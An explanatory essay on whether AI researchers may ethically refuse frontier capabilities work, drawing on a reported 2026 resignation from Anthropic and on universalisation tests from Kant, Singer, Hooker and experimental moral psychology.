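# May individual researchers refuse to build frontier AI? Universalisation tests and the free-rider objection

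## What it means to refuse frontier AI work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time and the systems that companies are building to surpass them. A few firms build most of these systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Some of the specialists they rely on decline or quit the work because they think it is wrong to take part. Their refusal resembles conscientious objection to military service. In both cases, people with the skill to do a job turn it down on moral grounds, whether or not they also campaign to stop others from doing it. The ethics of such refusal depends on some old questions about what individuals owe to a common effort, and on the newer question of whether this effort protects people or endangers them.

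### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he studied mathematics at Cambridge and briefly traded commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage in making a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. Will DePue, a former colleague, described this work as "building the brain". Other teams then shape the model's behaviour.

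His friends had not thought him especially likely to leave on ethical grounds. He had worried about superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) since his schooldays, but he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary. One friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it could endanger the world, but he stayed. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious than OpenAI, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported. He left the industry four months later.

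A talk with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year seems to have changed Coxon's mind, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese-language article that summarises interviews from New York magazine. Coxon recalled that some of those involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation, so he no longer held the assumption that had let him carry on.

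Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left two months short of that and gave up all of his, as he told Axios the day after he announced his resignation (*Scoop*). Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, however. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he told a Stanford audience that month that this stake was "blood money" but that he had kept it, and a few days later, after some ridicule, he promised to give its whole value to AI safety organisations. His sacrifice was real, but less complete than the first headlines implied. It is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though it does very little to show that he was right.

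He accused both companies of failing to act responsibly and of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the full thread of posts in which he explained this. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were racing to get there first because they believed that no one else would act responsibly.

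In interviews he was milder about his last employer. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two, and that he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. He feared that competitive pressure would later force it to skip steps. He also told the Wall Street Journal that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. His case rests mostly on this last claim, which condemns the enterprise as it now runs, at any company. Moving to a better employer, which he had already tried, would therefore be no remedy.

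It is less clear what Coxon wanted other researchers to do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took him to be calling on them to follow his lead, while the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) said he had called on them to rethink their work. The second reading fits his thread better, because he did not tell anyone to resign. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". He also wrote that he was optimistic about coordination, including agreements between American labs on the pace of development, and he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving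 model capabilities.

### Permitted, required, or a wrong to others

The question of whether Coxon did the right thing is too vague to answer, because people who ask it may want to know any of three things.

Refusing frontier AI work is permitted if a researcher can turn it down without acting wrongly. This standard is easy to meet, because people may decline most jobs for any reason or none. Anyone who thinks frontier AI is an exception has to point to a special duty to do the work, similar to a doctor's duty to help at the scene of a road accident.

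Or they may want to know whether refusal is required, so that a researcher who continues is acting wrongly. This is a much stronger claim, and a person can reject it while defending Coxon's freedom to leave. Coxon's own position leans towards it. If no company can build such systems responsibly under present conditions, it is hard to see how helping a company build them could be entirely acceptable. But he put his challenge to colleagues as a question, and one can still hold that leaving was admirable and staying was not wrong.

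The remaining possibility is that refusal wrongs somebody, meaning that particular people have a complaint against the person who refuses. The obvious candidates are the colleagues who carry on and the public they believe they are protecting. This possibility is partly independent of the other two. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to drive a stranger to hospital acts permissibly, and may even be obliged to do so, but she still owes the friend an explanation. Similarly, a researcher might be free to leave, all things considered, and still give his former colleagues a fair grievance.

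Much of the disagreement over refusal comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Calling the refuser a free rider implies that he wrongs the people who continue the work. The common reply that others will build it anyway is mainly a reason to doubt that he has a duty to refuse, and doesn't show that he is not permitted to. Coxon attributed a stronger argument against refusal to Anthropic's staff, that they have to build these systems because nobody else will do it responsibly. If that argument is sound, a careful researcher who quits is leaving a job where he was needed.

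### Capabilities work and safety work

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's personal estimate was that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade, and he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed in his job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents the two men as reaching opposite conclusions about the same argument, that stopping alone hands the lead to whoever worries least. That reading has some merit, but the two did different jobs, and a person could consistently hold that Coxon was right to leave his and that Hubinger is right to keep his.

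Refusing frontier AI work here means refusing capabilities work, which is research and engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Pretraining is a clear example. Refusal in this sense does not cover safety work, which aims to make the systems less dangerous. Safety work includes alignment (trying to make a system's behaviour match what people intend), testing models for hazardous abilities, and monitoring what they do.

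People in the industry dispute this line, with some reason. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at keeping to their users' intentions most of the time. They also hope that stronger models will find ways to make their successors safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed this idea in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. If this idea is correct, later safety work depends on pretraining research, and a researcher who refuses to do it withholds something the safety teams will need.

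The argument supports building stronger models at some pace, but it gives no reason to think that the pace set by competition is safe. When a more powerful model does depart from its users' intentions, the consequences can be more severe. Pachocki himself called it risky to race towards models that build their own improved versions, and he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the pace.

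Safety work can also help a company build frontier AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, and a good reputation for safety helps a company hire. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic because of its safety efforts and then worked on pretraining. Whether a job counts as frontier AI work therefore depends less on its title than on what the work mainly brings about and over what period, and for some jobs nobody will be able to tell. Other cases are clear. Pretraining the next model at a leading lab adds to what AI can do, whatever else it may later make possible.

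The same test distinguishes between resignations that the press tends to group together. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril"; he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). These were, or may have been, departures on principle, but unlike Coxon's, none was plainly a refusal to make AI more capable.

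### The forms that refusal takes

The most common form of refusal may well be never joining a lab, though resignations get more news coverage. A graduate with the right training, for example, might read about the labs and go to work on something else. No one can count such people, because they have nothing to resign from and seldom announce their decision. They also have the simplest moral position, since they have made no promise to an employer, taken no salary, and left no unfinished project to a colleague.

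A person who leaves has usually done some of the work already. Critics can ask why he did it for years, but his experience also gives his testimony some weight. He also has to decide whether to say anything in public. Coxon apparently thought of leaving and speaking out as separate steps. According to Huxiu, he first knew that he did not want to take part, then that he would resign, then that he would probably tell people, and he had no idea what would come after that. Speaking out can also put a person's money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found that he could lose the shares he had already earned unless he signed a promise not to disparage the company. He refused to sign and kept the shares in the end.

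Refusal can also be partial. An engineer may stay at a lab but ask to move from pretraining to safety testing, or decline to help with a training run that she thinks nobody understands well enough. Coxon's friend urged him to do something similar years before he quit. The partial refuser keeps her salary and can still see what is happening inside the lab. She is also the most exposed to complaints from colleagues, since one of them may have to do the work she declined. A researcher who objects to a task but still does it has protested, perhaps usefully, but has not refused. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants more staff to object loudly from inside, and thinks this works partly because companies fear losing the talent they need.

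Finally, people can refuse together. A group might stop work at the same time, or exchange conditional pledges to refuse, which take effect only if a stated number of others pledge the same. Joint refusal differs from separate resignations because each person acts on the assurance that others will too, and because a large enough group might stop a project. More than 1,100 lab employees took a weaker form of collective action in July 2026, when they signed a letter asking the American government to help pace development.

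A company can also refuse frontier AI work. "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI," Coxon said outside the company's headquarters in November. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing and training their successors with little human help. A company can halt a whole programme by refusing, but a single researcher can withdraw only their own labour, and much of the dispute about individual refusal is over how much that matters.

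### Levees, lakes and unpaid fares

Whether a researcher who refuses to build frontier AI wrongs those who continue depends on what kind of thing those who continue are producing. Three ideas from economics and moral philosophy help here.

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to produce it. For example, a levee that keeps a river out of a village protects every house behind it, and its builders could not exclude a villager who contributed nothing. Because its benefit is protection against a threat, the levee is also a defensive good, like an army.

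A collective hazard is the reverse, a danger that falls on everyone in a group whether or not they helped produce it. If most households around a lake run their waste into it, the water goes bad for everyone, including the one family that paid to have its waste taken away.

Free riding means enjoying a collective benefit while leaving others to carry a burden one ought to share. An everyday example is a man who rides a tram without a ticket. The tram would have run anyway, and carrying him costs almost nothing. The other passengers can still complain, because the service depends on people paying for it and he has left the paying to them. Their complaint holds even if he made the service no worse, but only if he owed the fare. A small child who travels free under the rules cheats no one. An inspector can put the man off the tram, but nobody can exclude a household from the protection of a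 levee, so free riding on public goods is easy and hard to punish.

The levee and the lake closely resemble each other, as some invented figures show. Suppose each place has ten households. A contribution to the levee costs a household £100 and raises the bank a little, which is worth £20 to each of the ten. If all contribute, each pays £100 and gets £200 of protection. A household that stays out while the other nine pay gets £180 of protection for nothing. At the lake, a waste pipe saves its owner £100 and does £20 of damage to each of the ten. If all lay pipes, each saves £100 and suffers £200 of damage. A household that stays out while the other nine lay pipes gives up the £100 saving and still suffers £180 of damage.

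At both the levee and the lake, one household declines to do what its neighbours are doing. The levee household benefits from its neighbours' effort, while the lake household makes a sacrifice that benefits its neighbours and gets nothing from them in return.

Both pictures appear in the argument about frontier AI. In the reasoning that Coxon reported from inside Anthropic, a careful lab at the front of the field is something like a levee, because it shields everyone from what less careful builders would do. Coxon's own description of the race is closer to the lake. So is the description in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, where Sharma and Monalisa observe that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible, much as each household can point out that its own pipe is small.

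People often judge a refusal by asking what would happen if everyone refused. The question is a rebuke to a household that will not pay for a levee, because the village would flood if nobody paid. It is closer to praise for a household that will not lay a waste pipe into a lake, because the lake would be clean if nobody laid one. People who ask the question of a researcher who turns down frontier AI work usually mean it as a rebuke. They are right to if the work protects people, but if it endangers them, the question gives a reason to refuse.

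## How universalisation tests judge a refusal

A colleague who asks a departing researcher what would happen if everyone refused is applying a universalisation test, which judges an act by what would follow, or what one could accept, if everyone in the same position did it. Immanuel Kant published the most famous one in 1785, and philosophers have devised several since. They disagree about what to imagine everyone doing, which matters a great deal when judging a refusal to build frontier AI.

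### Consistency and universal practice

Universalisation can mean two different things. The first is consistency, the principle that if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone relevantly like her in similar circumstances. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated this principle, and R. M. Hare made it central to his ethics in the 1950s. The second is universal practice, a test of whether the result would be acceptable if everybody did the act.

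*Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* illustrates the difference with a voter called Molly. She thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold, but voting is inconvenient and her vote will almost certainly not decide the election. If she stays at home, consistency requires her to accept that any other supporter of Stephen in the same position may stay at home too. She can accept this, because being in the same position includes being almost certain that one's vote will make no difference. The test of universal practice is harder for her to pass, because Leopold would win if all of Stephen's supporters stayed at home.

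Coxon can meet the demand for consistency. He would have to agree that anyone with his evidence and his job may leave as he did, and nothing he has said suggests he would deny it. But a pretraining researcher who stays at Anthropic can be just as consistent if she thinks anyone at a careful lab should carry on. A consistency test can rule out special pleading, as when a researcher wants his rivals to stop and exempts himself for no reason he can name, but it cannot show which of two consistent people is right. The free-rider objection therefore has to rely on universal practice.

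### Two reasons for turning down the same job

A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and for Kant it specifies what the person does, in what circumstances, and for what purpose. Two researchers could turn down the same pretraining job on different maxims. One might act on the conscientious maxim, "I will decline work that I judge gravely dangerous to others." The other might act on the free rider's maxim, "I will leave protective work to others so as to enjoy it at no cost." Both refuse the job, but their maxims differ in circumstances and purpose.

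It is difficult, but possible, to tell from outside which maxim a person holds. A free rider needs other people to keep working because he plans to benefit from what they produce, whereas a conscientious refuser would be glad if they stopped. Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might be necessary is therefore good evidence that he isn't a free rider, since a ban would stop the work a free rider relies on. The OpenAI shares he kept for a while are weaker evidence on the other side, because a person can profit from an enterprise he sincerely wants to halt.

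### Kant's formula of universal law

Kant held that one should act only on a maxim that one could at the same time will to become a universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating this formula as a procedure with four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances necessarily acts on it.
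3. Consider whether acting on the maxim is even conceivable in a world governed by that law.
4. If it is, consider whether one could rationally will to act on it in such a world.

A maxim that fails at step three involves a contradiction in conception. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone made false promises whenever it benefited them, and everyone knew this, the practice of promising could not exist. The man needs that practice to deceive his lender, so he is trying to conceive of a world that both has promises and lacks them. Kant concludes that one must never act on this maxim.

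A maxim can pass step three and still fail step four, which tests for a contradiction in the will. For example, we can conceive of a world in which nobody ever helps anybody. But we all want to be happy, and we rationally will the means that our happiness requires, which at some point will include other people's help. So we cannot also will a world where no help is available. This gives us a looser duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

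The free rider's maxim fails at step three. If everyone left protective work to others, nobody would do it, so there would be no protection to enjoy and no one to leave the work to. His plan depends on other people's effort, which would disappear if everyone adopted the plan, just as the liar's plan depends on trust that universal lying would destroy. Someone might object that a world without protection is easy to imagine, and that only the free rider's purpose is defeated. Many Kantians would accept that description. The maxim would then fail at step four, because he wants to be safe but has willed a world without the means to safety.

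The conscientious maxim passes step three easily. If everyone declined work they judged gravely dangerous to others, people could still take and refuse jobs, and the refuser's purpose of not endangering anyone would be better served than it is now. Step four is harder, because surgeons cut people open and virologists handle live pathogens to make vaccines. If "gravely dangerous" covered all such work, no one who wanted to stay healthy could will that everyone decline it. The maxim passes step four only if it refers to danger that the benefits of the work do not justify. This is surely what a conscientious refuser means, but it builds a judgement that his critics dispute into the maxim.

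If everyone followed the conscientious maxim, some people would turn down valuable work out of misplaced fear. That would be a real harm, but it seems smaller than the harm of a world where people do whatever they are paid to do, including work they believe is gravely dangerous to everyone else.

An act that passes all four steps is permissible, but not necessarily a duty. To show that refusing is a duty, one has to test the maxim of someone who continues the work, such as "I will do work that I judge gravely dangerous to others if it pays well." One can conceive of everyone acting on this maxim, but nobody who wants to survive could will it. So a researcher who shares Coxon's judgement of the danger must not stay for the salary. This result does not extend to a colleague who thinks the danger is small, or to one who stays in order to reduce it, because their maxims would need separate tests.

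Kant's procedure evaluates what a person wills, not how things turn out. Suppose that the frontier labs do protect people, as a levee does, and Coxon is wrong about them. He still has not acted on the free rider's maxim, because he never believed that they were protecting him, though one might blame him if he formed his opinion carelessly. A Kantian who calls a refuser a free rider is making a claim about motive, and must show that the refuser believed the work was protective and hoped to benefit from it.

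### Singer's generalisation argument

The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the most thorough defence of asking "What if everyone did that?" in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). His version, which he called the generalisation argument, holds that if the consequences of everyone doing something would be disastrous or undesirable, then no one ought to do it. In an example close to the present topic, he thought people were using this argument when they say, "If everyone refused to serve, we would lose the war."

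Singer derived the argument from two premises. According to his principle of consequences, if the results of everyone's doing an act would be disastrous, then not everyone ought to do it. According to his generalisation principle, if not everyone ought to do it, then no one ought to do it without adequate justification. *The Generalization Argument Defended* words the first premise so that it already ends in "no one ought", but that would leave the generalisation principle with nothing to add. Singer's argument thus combines both senses of universalisation. The first premise concerns the results of universal practice, and the second is the idea of consistency again, requiring that nobody exempt himself from what follows.

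Unlike Kant, Singer looks at results. On his argument, free riding is wrong because a community would be in serious trouble if nobody contributed to its protection, and wanting to avoid the burden is no justification. By contrast, if everyone declined work they judged gravely dangerous to others, we would lose some useful projects through error, but that would probably not be a disaster. A disaster would be quite likely if nobody ever declined such work. The argument therefore gives some support to a duty to refuse, at least where the person's judgement is sound.

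However, critics of a refusal seldom describe it in these terms. They say that Coxon declined frontier AI work, and ask what would happen if everyone declined it. An old example about farming shows why it is a mistake to move so quickly from that question to a duty.

#### Why nobody in particular has to farm

If no one farmed, everyone would starve. Singer's argument therefore seems to imply that no one ought to refrain from farming, and that every dentist and bus driver is doing something wrong. But if everyone farmed, and did nothing else for a living, no one would build houses, treat the sick or make tractors. That would also be a disaster, so by the same argument no one ought to farm. Together, the two conclusions imply that everyone acts wrongly, whether or not they farm.

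Singer called an argument of this kind invertible, and held that the generalisation argument does not apply when everyone's doing an act and no one's doing it would both be bad. There is a good reason for this rule. "Not everyone ought to refrain from farming" can mean that it would be bad if the whole population refrained, which is true. It can also mean that there are particular people who ought not to refrain, which does not follow. If a village of a hundred people needs ten farmers, any ten of them could meet that need, so the need alone does not determine which ten ought to farm.

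If only eight people farmed, the village might have to draw lots, and whoever lost would have a duty to farm. That duty would come from the shortage and the fairness of the lottery. The question "What if no one farmed?" doesn't create it, because we could ask the same question when there were ten farmers, or fifty.

The same goes for frontier AI. Suppose we would all be worse off if nobody built it. We would certainly also be worse off if everyone built it and did nothing else, so the argument is invertible and cannot make building frontier AI anyone's duty. If we would not be worse off without frontier AI, the argument against refusal fails because its premise is false.

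A critic can reply that by "everyone" he meant everyone with the necessary skills. This narrows the test's reference class, the group that "everyone" refers to, but the argument is still invertible. If every qualified person did capabilities work, no one would be left to test models for hazardous abilities or to teach the next generation of students. He could narrow the class again, to people who have received an offer to do capabilities work at a frontier lab. If all of them accepted, the result would not be very different from the present, so the argument would no longer be invertible. But it would then depend entirely on the claim that it would be bad if all of them declined.

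The farming example also helps show what counts as free riding. Someone who steals bread is free riding on farmers, but a dentist who never farms is not, because she pays for her bread. People usually owe a shared enterprise a fair contribution, which may be money or a different kind of work, and only rarely a particular occupation. So even if frontier labs do protect the public, a researcher who turns them down has not thereby failed to do her share. Whether she has depends on what else she does and whether capabilities work is the only form her share could take.

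#### What everyone feels free to do

Another way to handle such cases is to ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the thing, rather than if everyone did it. Hooker and *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) both reach this conclusion. Hooker points out that a person may sit in a particular canoe even though it would sink if everyone did. The paper makes the same point about becoming a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. We all feel free to become dentists already, and this does no harm because most of us don't want to.

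Refusal fares much better when the test asks what would happen if everyone felt free to refuse. Most AI researchers in industry are already free to leave, and most stay because the work is interesting and extremely well paid, so the labs would probably not empty. They could shrink if many employees stay only because they think leaving would be disloyal, but no one knows how many do. Still, a critic has some trouble combining this test with the common reply that others will build frontier AI anyway. If plenty of people would keep building when everyone felt free to refuse, that freedom does not deprive the public of whatever protection the builders provide.

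### How to describe the act

The verdict in all these tests depends on how the act is described. Coxon's resignation can accurately be described as leaving a job, refusing to do pretraining, declining work he considered gravely dangerous, or quitting Anthropic two months before his shares vested. It would be a calamity if everyone left their jobs, but if everyone quit Anthropic two months before their shares vested, the harm would be mainly to Anthropic.

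A description can also be too specific for the test to work. Levine and colleagues imagine that a man named John uses a new fishing hook on 17 July. They ask whether the rule to universalise is that everybody may use the hook, everybody may use it on 17 July, or everybody named John may use it. A free rider could get almost any maxim through the test by adding enough detail, because a rule that applies to one person on one day has the same consequences as the single act.

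Kant's account of maxims gives a partial answer. The right description of an action is the one under which the person actually acts, so it should include a detail only if that detail made a difference to him. John would have used the hook on 18 July as well, so the description should omit the date. Coxon had concluded that no company could do the work responsibly, so he would presumably have refused it at OpenAI too, and the description should also omit Anthropic's name. It should include his judgement of the danger, because without that he would probably have stayed. By this standard, "declining frontier AI work" is a poor statement of his maxim because it leaves out his reason.

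People do not always know why they act, though, and they have an interest in flattering themselves. A researcher who is tired of the hours may tell himself that he is leaving on principle. Singer's approach has less of this problem because it applies to kinds of act that outsiders can observe, but it then needs a way to decide which kinds count. He added a restriction to exclude arbitrary ones. If everyone ate dinner at six o'clock, nobody would be left to run essential services, yet it is not wrong to eat at six. The same reasoning would apply to every other time, and so would forbid dinner altogether. Singer took this as a sign that the hour was never morally relevant. His restriction excludes some bad descriptions of an act but does not determine which of the remaining ones is correct.

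### Hooker's rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists compare whole moral codes rather than testing single acts. The philosopher Brad Hooker gives the best-known recent version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He holds that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Value is measured in well-being, with some priority for the worst off. If two codes have equal expected value, the one closer to conventional morality is chosen.

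Hooker takes an "overwhelming majority" to be 90 per cent. He sets the figure below 100 per cent because a realistic code needs rules about punishing wrongdoers, and a society of perfectly moral people would have no use for them. He admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defends it as a compromise between keeping the ideal of rules that everyone accepts and leaving room for rules about people who do not accept them.

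Expected value here takes into account the burden of teaching the code. In the encyclopedia's example, a simple code has a value of *n* once people have accepted it, and a more demanding code has a value of *n* + 5. Teaching the simple code subtracts 1 and teaching the demanding one subtracts 7, which leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code has the higher expected value. Codes full of exceptions also do badly, because people tempted to break a rule will persuade themselves that one of the exceptions covers them.

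A code that required people to leave protective work to others whenever they could get away with it would score very badly on this measure. Levees would go unbuilt, and people would stop trusting their neighbours to do their part. So free riding is wrong under Hooker's theory, for much the same reason as it is under Singer's argument.

The conscientious maxim has a good claim to a place in the best code. A rule that permits people to decline work they judge gravely dangerous to others is short and easy to teach. It also lets people with relevant knowledge hinder dangerous projects by refusing to take part. It would sometimes stop good projects, but an employer can usually find someone who judges differently, whereas a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. The obvious rival is a rule that requires people with rare skills to do whatever protective work society needs, whatever they think of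 it. Such a rule would be hard to instil, because it asks people to give up their choice of career, act against their own judgement of what is dangerous, and let someone else decide what counts as protective.

This result is complicated by a rule about preventing disaster, which Hooker and other rule consequentialists include in the ideal code. The rule overrides the others when following them would be catastrophic. Someone who believes that the world will suffer a catastrophe unless careful people build frontier AI can cite this rule against refusal, while someone who believes that building it will cause the catastrophe can cite the same rule for a duty to refuse. The ideal code would require both of them to prevent disaster, which would not narrow their disagreement.

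The other complication is how fast circumstances change. Hooker asks which rules would be best to instil in each new generation, and *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* raises the problem of how such a code could adapt when circumstances change within a generation. Its example is hunting, which does more harm as an area's population grows. Frontier AI changes circumstances much faster. The ideal code will therefore contain general rules about danger and fair contribution, and is unlikely to include one about pretraining. People will have to apply those general rules to a technology that did not exist when they learned them.

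The same paper also objects, more basically, that when Molly asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home, she is thinking about people who are deciding now, for much the same reasons as she is, and not about what to teach the next generation. The paper proposes instead to take account of what it calls algorithmic dependence, roughly the way the decisions of people who reason alike vary together. In its example, a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets $10 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither can influence the other, so by ordinary causal reasoning each should defect, and both end up with $1. If each takes into account that her twin will reason as she does, both can get $5.

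This gives the reference class a more principled basis. For a researcher considering leaving, "everyone" would mean the people whose deliberations resemble his closely enough for their decisions to match. They are probably a minority of the people in the labs, perhaps a small one. He could then regard his decision as settling what that group does, which is more than one resignation and far less than a worldwide halt. He would still need to know whether the group's withdrawal would be good or bad.

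### How people universalise in practice

Levine and colleagues asked whether ordinary people reason in this way. They focused on what they call threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. A single act in these cases makes nobody worse off, so a person who condemns it must have a reason other than the harm it does, and may be thinking about what would happen if others did the same.

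Their model compares two imagined worlds. In one, everybody feels bound not to act, so the number of people acting is zero. In the other, everybody feels free to act, so the number acting is *nᵢ*, the number who would like to. Writing *U* for the total well-being in each world, the probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

where τ is how strongly the difference in well-being affects the judgement and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If general freedom would make things much worse, U(0) − U(*nᵢ*) is large and approval becomes unlikely.

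In the first of five studies, 150 people recruited online read twelve short stories about wrongdoing and said which of four explanations of the wrong they found convincing. Twenty failed an attention check. In 77 per cent of responses to the threshold problems, participants accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone acted that way. They accepted the explanation that the act had harmed someone in only 20 per cent.

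The main experiment used a story about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook comes on sale. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. A man named John wants to use it. In one version none of the others is interested, and in the other they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it because they are worried about the fish. In both versions John knows that nobody else will use it, so his own hook will do no damage. Of about 600 participants, 76 per cent found it acceptable for John to use the hook when the others were uninterested, and 44 per cent when they were interested. Four similar stories, about gathering mushrooms or clams and hunting birds or rabbits, gave similar results.

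To check whether participants were only picking up a local norm against the hook, the researchers ran a version with 250 participants in which John's neighbours always refused to use it out of attachment to traditional fishing. They varied only whether there was a point at which the fish would die out. When there was such a point, 51 per cent approved of John's using the hook, compared with 93 per cent when there was not. A further study put John in charge of a tour boat, whose profits would not suffer if the fish disappeared. Even so, participants were less willing to let him use a harmful motor oil when many others wanted to use it. They seem to have been concerned with everybody's welfare and not, as some Kantians would have it, with whether John's own plan would defeat itself.

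Children may do something similar. The team asked 191 children aged four to eleven, recruited on Boston Common, about stories such as one in which a boy takes a stone from a path for his collection. In the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve when no one else wanted a stone. The evidence is thin, though. Of the 180 children who heard two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

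Adults also disagreed. When the researchers gradually varied the number of interested people, 55 per cent of participants approved of John's act every time and 18 per cent disapproved every time. Only 27 per cent changed their verdict with the numbers, at about the point where the fish would start to die. The researchers had also excluded many participants for failing questions about the story, including half of the 700 in this study. Some exclusions are reasonable, since a person who does not believe that the others will leave the hook alone is judging a different case. But the percentages describe people who can keep the details of an artificial story in mind, and may not describe the public.

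The experiments give good evidence that some people really do universalise when they make moral judgements, but they do not show that these people judge rightly. The participants who thought John could use his harmless hook may have been right. Levine and colleagues claim only to describe one of several mechanisms of moral judgement.

Their most useful result for the present question is that approval of using the hook rose from 51 to 93 per cent because participants learned that the fish would survive however many people used it. The hook and the number of neighbours who declined to use it were the same in both cases. The experimenters could stipulate that the fish would survive because the lake was fictional.

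### A world where no one builds

Nobody can reliably tell a researcher what would happen if no one built frontier AI, yet each universal-practice test depends on the answer. A Kantian needs it to decide whether a refuser who sincerely calls the work dangerous has described it correctly. Singer's argument starts from the premise that universal refusal would be disastrous or at least undesirable, and Hooker has to assign expected values to codes under which people refuse more or less often. Universalising cannot supply these judgements, because it only extends to everyone a verdict reached by other means.

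*The true function of the generalization argument* (1970) argues that people ask "What if everyone did that?" only to challenge someone who violates the rules of an existing institution. They are not calculating consequences, on this account, and the question gets its moral force from the institution. This fits the tram, which has fares, and an army with conscription. It fits frontier AI badly, because no institution assigns capabilities work to researchers as their share of a common burden. If the account is right, the question has very little force against a refuser. But the account makes morality depend a lot on which institutions exist, and some institutions have rules that ought to be broken.

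Asking what would happen if everyone refused to build frontier AI also helps the defenders of frontier labs less than it first appears. The argument Coxon reported from inside Anthropic was that careful people must build it because careless people otherwise will. If everyone refused, the careless people would have stopped too, and that argument would give careful people no reason to build.

A defender can reply in two ways. He can say that frontier AI protects us from other things, such as disease, and that we would miss it even if nobody were racing. Whether a world without frontier AI would be better or worse then depends on AI's likely effects. Or he can say that he was talking only about scrupulous people, whose departure would leave the field to the rest. That is a serious worry, but it concerns a world in which only some people refuse, so he can no longer support it by asking what would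 happen if everyone did.

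## The view that anyone may decline such work

Even people who think the world needs frontier AI can accept that no particular person has to build it, just as no particular person has to farm. On this view, a researcher may turn down capabilities work even if it is safe, so she does not have to show that it is dangerous.

### Free choice of work

The law already leaves a researcher free to decline to build frontier AI. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to free choice of employment. A lab that wants to hire her has to attract her with pay, colleagues or a mission, and she can turn it down without giving a reason.

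Two resignations in February 2026 illustrate how little the freedom to decline such work depends on the reason given. According to Entrepreneur, Mrinank Sharma wrote in a letter to colleagues at Anthropic that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, which could be said of almost any workplace. Zoë Hitzig was more specific in a New York Times essay, expressing "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising strategy and about ChatGPT's potential for manipulating its users. Someone could share her worry and still happily train more capable models at a company that sold no advertising. A reader could find both explanations unconvincing and still think that both researchers were free to leave.

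However, the legal freedom to refuse does not make refusal morally permissible. A man is legally free to ignore his brother's phone calls for a year, but he may still be treating him badly. Anyone who defends refusal on moral grounds must explain why other people's needs do not settle what a person works on.

One reason for this view is that work takes up so much of a person's life. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called conscription a "drastic interference with the basic liberties" of citizens and thought that only the defence of liberty itself could justify it. If a state needs so strong a reason to claim a few years of someone's life, a company's need for staff cannot oblige anyone to give it a career.

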